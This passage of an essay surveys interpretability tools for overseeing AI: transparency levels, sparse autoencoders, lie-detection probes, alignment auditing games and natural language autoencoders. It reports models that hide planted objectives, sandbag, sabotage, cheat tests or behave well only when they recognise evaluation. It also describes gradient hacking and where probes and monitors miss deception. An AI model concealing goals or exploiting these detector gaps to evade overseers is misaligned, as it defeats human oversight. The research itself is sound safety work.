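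Later research gives his doubt some support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that networks do not divide naturally even into the components their designers gave them. A single neuron often responds to several kinds of feature, and so does a single attention head, a component that language models use to carry information from one word to another. Nobody had trained these networks to keep their functions apart, so the evidence does not refute Hubinger's sketch, but it suggests that the separation will not happen by itself.

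Models also solve problems in ways an overseer might not think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but an overseer who searched the network for that method would have missed the one it was using. The network used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

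### Detecting a deceptive model or preventing one

How strong the tools had to be depended mainly on whether they would ever be used on a model that was already deceptive. The critic who disagreed with Hubinger about catching deception late thought that tools designed by people would be little more than a crutch for the overseer. The critic wanted the overseer to learn as part of a generative adversarial network does. In such a system, one network produces fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The second network learns on its own which features distinguish fakes, and it keeps learning as the fakes improve.

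Hubinger wanted to prevent a deceptive model from forming by checking for the loss of myopia. The tools would then never have to work on a model that was trying to fool them. This makes each inspection easier but requires inspections throughout training. One reason is that a model might influence how training changes it, which is called gradient hacking, and an overseer who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether this has happened. *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* (2022) adds that inspections must begin very close to the start, since a model that has trained for a while without them may already be misaligned. The post counts all but two of Hubinger's 11 proposals as relying on this kind of oversight.

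If M loses its myopia and becomes deceptive before the next inspection, the overseer still needs tools that can detect a model that is already deceptive. The critic agreed that watching M throughout training would make it much safer, but did not think the approach was doomed without this.

### Later estimates of the required level

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) turns these distinctions into a scale of eight levels of ability, most of which depend on lower ones. It separates best-case transparency, which means understanding particular parts of a model well, from worst-case transparency, which means answering questions about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain kind of goal anywhere. The levels also differ in how the tools relate to training and whether they work on deceptive models.

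| What the tools can do | Parts of a model | Whole model, not deceptive | Whole model, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a trained model | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Stay accurate when developers train on their output | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |

Level 7 appears twice because Hubinger suspected that the only way to understand a deceptive model fully was to understand how it had developed.

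Hubinger thought scale was the only obstacle to level 1. More researchers using existing methods might be able to explain most of an important model, though doing this quickly for any model would require automation. Researchers had produced a few results at level 2. For example, Olsson and colleagues had found a point in training when language models develop attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, these heads predict B the next time A appears. Hubinger found essentially no progress at level 3.

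Level 1 offers no assurance about deception, which could come from parts that nobody understands or from interactions between well-understood parts. The tools at levels 4 and 5 work only if the model is not deceptive, but they cannot establish whether it is, so an overseer would not know whether to trust a result that showed no problems.

Hubinger put the tipping point at level 6. Developers could then train a model to have a chosen property throughout, as relaxed adversarial training requires, as long as the model never became deceptive. They would keep it from becoming deceptive by enforcing a property such as myopia, an approach he now called precursor checking. His example this time was a limit on how far ahead the model plans. He acknowledged that this might not be enough, because a model that plans only a short way ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave like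 one that plans much further.

Hubinger thought levels 7 and 8 were harder than level 6 because their tools have to withstand a deceptive model rather than only gradient descent. Gradient descent has some advantages over the model, since it can change the weights directly and training generally uses far more computing power than running the model. But it works by small, simple steps that researchers might learn to follow, while a deceptive model can plan. Such a model might not need to know which tools the overseer had. It could decide to behave well until something very strange happened, and think about deception as little as possible until then. Hubinger compared this to fooling a lie detector, which he guessed people could learn to do just by reasoning about how the machine works.

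On this scale, a person who inspects a finished model without help needs level 7 to rule out deception. Level 4 could be enough for intermittent oversight if every inspection happened before deception began. Debate is harder to place on it, because a debater may argue for an answer it believes is false without trying to manipulate its own training.

One reader disputed the order of the levels, doubting that understanding how training changes a model would do much to make tools withstand training. Another questioned whether anyone could test the higher levels without a naturally deceptive model. Tools might work on every deceptive model researchers had deliberately built and still fail on one whose reasoning was hidden in a way nobody had anticipated.

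Other researchers have set a lower bar for the tools. One commenter in a discussion of Olah's and Hubinger's views agreed that transparency was unlikely to prove an advanced system safe, but argued that if AI improved gradually, developers could use transparency like any other engineering test, and it would be worth having even if it caught only some faults. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) treats interpretability as one of several routes to transparency. Another is to build an agent from opaque parts arranged so that people can follow how the whole works. The essay also expects behavioural experiments to help a great deal, especially if AI systems do much of the work. The tools would not need to find any faults that these experiments could rule out.

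*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose 29 authors include Saunders, defines understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This definition covers both standards. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is close to the coverage that Hubinger's schemes needed, but a tool could meet a practical goal, such as improving a network's design, and still miss a dangerous fault. In the paper, Sharkey and colleagues judged that the field had "considerable distance to cover" before it made satisfactory progress towards most of its goals, which include monitoring models for dangerous reasoning.

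FAR.AI reached a similar judgement about lie detectors that read a model's internals. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* explains that an effective detector would let developers find and correct failures one after another, instead of having to get alignment right the first time. If detectors also stayed accurate under the pressure of training, developers could use them to shape models as well as monitor them. FAR.AI judged that "the research is not there yet".

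## What can sparse autoencoders and probes tell an overseer?

Two kinds of transparency tool are now practical enough to test on large language models. An overseer can use a probe to look for one property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, breaks the model's activations into a long list of features without the overseer having to choose a property first. The overseer can then see which features are active on a given text.

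### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, each as a pattern across many neurons, which is why single neurons are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover these patterns. It relies on the idea that a large collection of texts covers many concepts but any one passage contains only a few, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*.

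Researchers record the model's activations on a large amount of text and train the SAE to rebuild them from a few features at a time. For an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′f + b′

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a list of feature values, f. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has its own direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts W, b, W′ and b′ to minimise

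loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature values, and λ sets how heavily this sum is penalised, so training favours reconstructions that use few features. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives this as the simplest form of SAE. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest feature values for each input.

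As a toy example, take a layer with two neurons and an SAE that has learned four features.

| Feature | Label | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer records | (1, 1) |
| 2 | Concealing something | (1, −1) |
| 3 | Poetry | (−1, 1) |
| 4 | Football | (−1, −1) |

Let the activation be x = (4, 2). To score a feature, this encoder multiplies each number in x by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products, halves the sum and subtracts 0.1. Feature 1 gets (4 + 2)/2 − 0.1 = 2.9 and feature 2 gets (4 − 2)/2 − 0.1 = 0.9. The other two scores are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and f = (2.9, 0.9, 0, 0). Both features affect both neurons, so an overseer could not work out these values from either neuron alone.

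The decoder, whose b′ is zero here, returns 2.9 × (1, 1) + 0.9 × (1, −1) = (3.8, 2.0). The first number is off by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 3.8 = 1.52 and the loss is 1.56. Feature values of 3 and 1 would rebuild x perfectly, but the loss would be 0.4 × 4 = 1.60. With these directions, training therefore leads to a slightly wrong reconstruction.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a single layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers show a language model some texts on which a feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. They can check the label by asking a model which new texts the label fits and comparing the answers with the feature's actual values.

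An overseer who sees that the "concealing something" feature is active can switch it off to test whether it affects the model's answer. In the toy example, this means subtracting 0.9 × (1, −1) from the activation, which gives (3.1, 2.9), and running the remaining layers on the result. If the model had denied that a software update sends out customer records and now admits it, the feature probably contributed to the denial. If the answer stays the same, the label may be wrong or later layers may have compensated for the change.

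Changing a feature can also have unwanted effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that turning up the features behind a model's refusals made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers but worse at a range of ordinary tasks.

### What an SAE leaves out

The overseer sees only what the SAE reconstructs, and in a real model the part it fails to reconstruct may contain the information the overseer needs. The SAE can also divide concepts in unhelpful ways. "Concealing something" might split into separate features for hiding facts from customers, from the police and from a spouse. A general feature may also fail to activate on some examples because a narrower one activates instead, which researchers call feature absorption. An overseer who watched only the general feature would miss those cases.

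An SAE may miss some concepts altogether. Researchers cannot count the features it misses in a real language model because nobody has a list of the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested SAEs on artificial activations made from features they had chosen. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

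A probe trained on labelled examples can find features that an SAE misses. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also used artificial activations and compared the two methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

Labels are another source of error. A label may fit the texts that activate a feature most strongly but not those that activate it weakly. Smith and colleagues found that these weaker activations often do not seem interpretable. They also warned against judging an SAE by its average label quality. An SAE could have an excellent average because thousands of its rare features have perfect labels, while a few uninterpretable features account for most of the reconstruction. The overseer would then understand little of what the model was doing on a typical input.

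### SAEs against simple probes

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether these flaws mattered on a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, text designed to get round a model's safety training. The researchers expected SAEs to do especially well on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

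The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. It also made harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous request contained. Another 3,850 examples, drawn from other datasets, tested performance on unfamiliar data. They used two new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions, such as repeating a dangerous request in capitals.

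The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data.

A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. One with about 20 features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered its AUROC by less than 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, because the SAE had discarded some of the information the probe used.

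The SAE did help improve the probes' training data. One of the features that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions, and removed this and other accidental differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the probes might have learned to tell the collections apart by their question marks.

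Other comparisons gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and made them harder with scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled data. SAEs won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, early gains for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that both probes and simply asking a language model detected them better than SAEs did.

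Some later papers report better results for SAE classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that these results need not contradict the earlier negative ones, because the studies combined information across words differently and compared SAEs with different methods.

### Pragmatic interpretability

The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority after this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on current models that would show progress, and tries the simplest methods first. The team thought it had wasted time in 2024 trying to get better reconstructions from fewer features without knowing what better scores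 would make possible.

Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran. Misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this method, which is much simpler.

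The change of approach matters for Hubinger's schemes because several of them need assurance about the whole model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes the hope of reverse-engineering a model fully enough to rule out deception as a narrow view of what interpretability can offer. The team could not rule out that more ambitious work would eventually succeed, but it thought near-complete understanding was far out of reach.

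### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues argued that critics had tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In the negative results, the researcher names a concept and the tool has to detect or change it. Probes have an advantage on such tasks because they learn from labelled examples and use the full activations, while an SAE's reconstruction contains less information. But a probe cannot suggest a concept that nobody has named. SAEs have done better at suggesting new concepts. For instance, they have helped find which concepts in a headline predict how many clicks it gets, and what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem. Nanda agreed that SAEs are good at producing unexpected hypotheses. The DeepMind team also counted the discovery of a hidden goal in a model among SAEs' successes.

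Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the result was weak evidence about the quality of the features, because even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce classifiers that generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the feature labels and decide which features the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had updated because of many disappointments, not this experiment alone, and that finding uses for SAEs should not have been so hard if they were as good as people had hoped.

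Marks attributed only about 35% of the value of interpretability to finding unexpected problems. He saw more value in cases where the overseer knows what to look for but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it expects them to believe. If people are usually right in the training data, the answers will be the same either way, and a probe trained on them cannot distinguish the two. An overseer might still be able to tell which the model is doing by reading the features behind each answer. His best example was an experiment that stopped a classifier from using gender to predict people's occupations, without labelled data on gender. He later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had looked. Another commenter doubted that overseers would often be unable to collect the data they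 needed.

One reader suggested that an SAE might find the model's own concept, which need not match a human one. The reader compared this to a general leading foreign troops who have a slightly different idea of honour. The general needs to understand their idea to predict what they will do. On this view, a better test would be whether SAE features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request.

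### Probes for deception

An overseer who already knows what to look for can use a probe. Lying has been the main target, because an overseer with a reliable lie detector could ask a model about its goals. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) identified an error in how the 2025 study's released code set the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

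A high AUROC can hide this kind of weakness. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that falsified things under pressure. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. If a detector with the 18.9% and 1% rates checked 100,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, it would catch about 19 and raise 999 false alarms.

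Probes can also fail on deception that differs from their training examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on flattery and on lies told by a model asked to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the types did well on all of them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by up to 0.108. But an overseer can choose the best probe only if it knows in advance how the model will deceive.

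A probe may even learn something that tends to accompany honesty instead of honesty itself. Models usually follow instructions and usually tell the truth, so a probe can easily confuse the two. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated them with questions such as 7 + 6, where the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets. The false answer "[11]" followed the instructions, while the true answer "(13)" did not. With one exception, which was unreliable elsewhere, the earlier probes rated the false answers that followed instructions as more truthful than the true answers that didn't, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. A probe like this would be unreliable in a debate whose rules require a debater to defend an answer it disbelieves.

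The researchers also had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role. Most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 when the true answers came from the normal role and the false ones from the character. But a probe could separate these answers just by detecting which role the model was playing. When the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

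von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the harder version of the test. This supports their explanation of the failures, but other confusions probably remain. On a newer model, one of the earlier probes passed all three of their tests for accidental cues almost perfectly and still scored only 0.171 on the role-play test.

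Concealing a goal is very different from playing a character. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to conceal goals, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they knew they were lying. One model, which believed its user was a woman, used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The two probes and a third detector based on the probabilities of the model's replies had median scores of 0.81–0.85 on the original models, which lied when the prompt asked them to. The medians fell to 0.50–0.65 on the trained liars. A language model that read the liars' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning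 to verify the lies. Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors might be useful alongside other checks, but could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

### The FIBS probes

In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI) reported much better results with more varied training data and more complex probes. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts end in a false statement. Nearly all of these statements contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the same labels work for any competent model. About three-quarters of the transcripts consist of existing material followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

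The researchers' simplest probe averages linear classifiers from six layers, and their most complex combines all six across many words. To use a probe, they add a question about the model's behavior and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

The researchers tested the probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a secret task alongside an ordinary one. In a set of scenarios called SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions. In a second set, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The table gives the share of steps that the best probe flagged in SHADE-Arena after an agent began its secret task. The researchers set the thresholds on the same data, which may make the results look slightly better than they would be in use.

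| Agent | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 93.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 89.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 14.0% | 28.2% |

When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript. When the agent was Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the best probe by reading the transcript. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the agents' activations could reflect their secret instructions, which the models reading the transcripts did not see. But a probe could not succeed just by detecting those instructions, because steps from before the secret task began counted as innocent.

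The probes also worked on lies that a reader could not identify from the text. Several Chinese models repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions that apparently contradict their beliefs. All four types of probe separated these answers from truthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. On five, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. Showing that last model an example of its own behaviour raised the score to 0.93, possibly because it had not believed it had such a goal until then. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier balanced accuracies, which depend on where the researchers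 set the threshold.

It is unclear how much the overseer gained here from access to the models' internals. The researchers also asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of a confession and a denial. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this simple test and 0.908 for the most complex probe.

### Coverage, reliability and cost

Neither tool provides the coverage most of Hubinger's schemes need. An SAE can draw attention to an unexpected feature, but nobody can tell an overseer which features its dictionary is missing. The FIBS probes detect only statements the model believes to be false. They are not meant to detect true but misleading statements or an intention to deceive, so a deceptively aligned model could pass if it never has to lie about its goals.

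A model's beliefs may also vary with the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to recommend a particular company to business customers and to deny doing so. With those customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With users of the free service, for whom the model behaved normally, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model in its free-service role did not believe it had the goal. An overseer who inspected the model only in that role would have found almost no sign of the goal.

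Probes have become more reliable, at least on models that have not trained against them. The FIBS probes worked on models that researchers had trained to lie about their goals, which is closer to Hubinger's concern than lying on request. But even the best result in SHADE-Arena missed about a quarter of the harmful steps at a 1% false-alarm rate, and at that rate an agent that takes 1,000 innocent steps would set off about ten false alarms. That may be good enough to choose cases for closer inspection, but it is not enough to certify that a model is safe.

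Probes do meet the demand for tools that use little compute. The simplest FIBS probe for Qwen3.5-397B has 24,582 parameters and the largest about 7.3 million, compared with 397 billion in the model itself. The probes use activations that the model computes anyway, plus those for one short question, so it would be practical for developers to run them throughout training or in every debate. SAEs take much more work to set up, because developers have to train a large dictionary on a model's activations and label its features before an overseer can use them.

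## Have overseers with these tools found problems hidden in models?

Overseers who use probes and sparse autoencoders still have to know where to look and what the evidence means. Alignment audits test this ability by having people or AI agents investigate a model for problems that nobody has described to them. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025 and has done the same with later models.

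Audits are the closest existing practice to the inspections Hubinger proposed, but most happen after training rather than throughout it. The auditor is also usually a person or a separate AI system rather than an amplified copy of the model. This largely avoids the recursion problem, because such an auditor has no obvious reason to protect the model. But these audits provide little evidence about whether developers could trust a model to help inspect itself.

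### An objective planted by researchers

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to test whether audits miss faults. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a known problem and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the target model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that did whatever it believed a reward model, the stand-in for human raters, would score highly. To plant this objective, the researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others were harmful, such as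 a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the model's hidden objective. In a later game with models that deliberately underperformed, questioning the models was not enough to identify them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in the earlier work on the Haiku model depended on access to its training data. An auditor who searches that data for "reward model" finds the invented paper almost immediately. The data responsible for a real fault might be extremely rare, or there might be no specific data to find.

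It is unclear how much the SAE helped beyond what a search of the data could do. AI agents that later played the same game could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the SAE trained on the target's data was mainly a complicated way of searching for the incriminating documents. An SAE may also have no feature for an idea that rarely appears in its training data, or for an idea that the model has pieced together from many documents.

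### AI agents as auditors

Researchers can repeat an auditing game with an AI agent as often as they like, because the agent starts each run without knowing the answer, unlike a person who has already learned it. Auditing agents are also the closest current practice to amplification with transparency tools, since an AI system does much of the inspection for a person.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced several auditing agents in 2025. One of them could chat with a target model that had a hidden objective, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the tools suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this with a few questions. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to stick with an early idea, so the researchers ran many at once and combined their findings,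 which raised the success rate to 42%. They had developed the agent on this same auditing game, so it might do worse on others.

*AuditBench* is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from demonstrations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using examples of good concealment. For half of the models, they also penalised confessions, which worked better. With this stronger method, they report, confession rates fell from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents and from about 9% to 1% for models trained on demonstrations.

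The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and it won if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of tool and target.

The three best tools did not need access to the target's internals. They made the target continue plain text, write the user's next message or begin its answer with words the agent had chosen. They did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to think of the prompts itself, but became much more effective when a second model supplied many varied prompts.

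| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with supplied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with supplied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, with supplied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The researchers tested five tools that use a model's internals, including activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On average, these tools helped only with the easiest targets.

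| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These models had learned not to confess, but nobody had trained them to disguise their activations. Even so, tools that used the models' internals hurt performance on the models that had best learned not to confess. Tools that did not use internals also struggled with the hardest group, the models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

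Some tools clearly helped on particular models, though the averages don't show it. One model argued against AI regulation when people asked about specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs by chatting alone. With an SAE, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in eight runs. An activation oracle raised this to 14, but two of the tools that needed no internals each reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No tool that used internals helped the agent find this, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

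### Good evidence and wrong conclusions

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether a tool's output contained the answer, regardless of whether the agent found it. Some tools did well on this check but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion without supplied prompts, the agent never tried it. In other cases, the tool misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

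The agent could also have the right evidence but fail to understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE gave the agent a strong clue by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model was cheating. Hubinger's schemes need an overseer that can work out what such clues suggest and test it, and a better transparency tool would not necessarily give the overseer that ability. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

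A person can make up for some of these failures. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly, while the agent's own reports and scores clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs.

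The agent had noticed the other two. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this information when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. The researcher recovered it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Amplification also depends on combining many small answers into a large one, so it could lose a serious finding in the same way. The audit relied on the models' behaviour, not their internals, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

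### Natural language autoencoders

Much of the difficulty with SAEs and similar tools is that someone has to interpret their output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the target, the model under inspection. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from this description alone.

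The researchers train both on how close the reconstruction comes. If h is the activation, z the verbaliser's description and AR(z) the reconstruction, they minimise

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. To report accuracy, the researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

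FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For example, if guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.40 and the NLA gives 0.12, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions turned to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which already gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing the order of their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse,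 so most of the information appears to be in the plain meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For example, an NLA's description of activations from a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. More training did not reduce the rate of false statements. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about what the model was thinking that way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible thought that was never in the activation.

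One way to test such a claim is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 in its instructions that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in these descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the NLA had captured something that influenced the answer, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

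An NLA comes closer than most auditing tools to having a model inspect itself, because its verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that even a deceptive model's verbaliser may report honestly, because training rewards it for including whatever is in the activation. I find this plausible for information that makes up a large part of the activation, but leaving out a small detail would barely reduce the verbaliser's reward. A model may also represent things it cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

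An NLA generates about 500 tokens, or word fragments, for every activation it reads, so running it on every token becomes impractical once a transcript exceeds about 10,000 tokens. Developers can feasibly check selected passages at intervals, as intermittent oversight would require, but they can't feasibly read every activation during a large training run.

### NLAs in the auditing game

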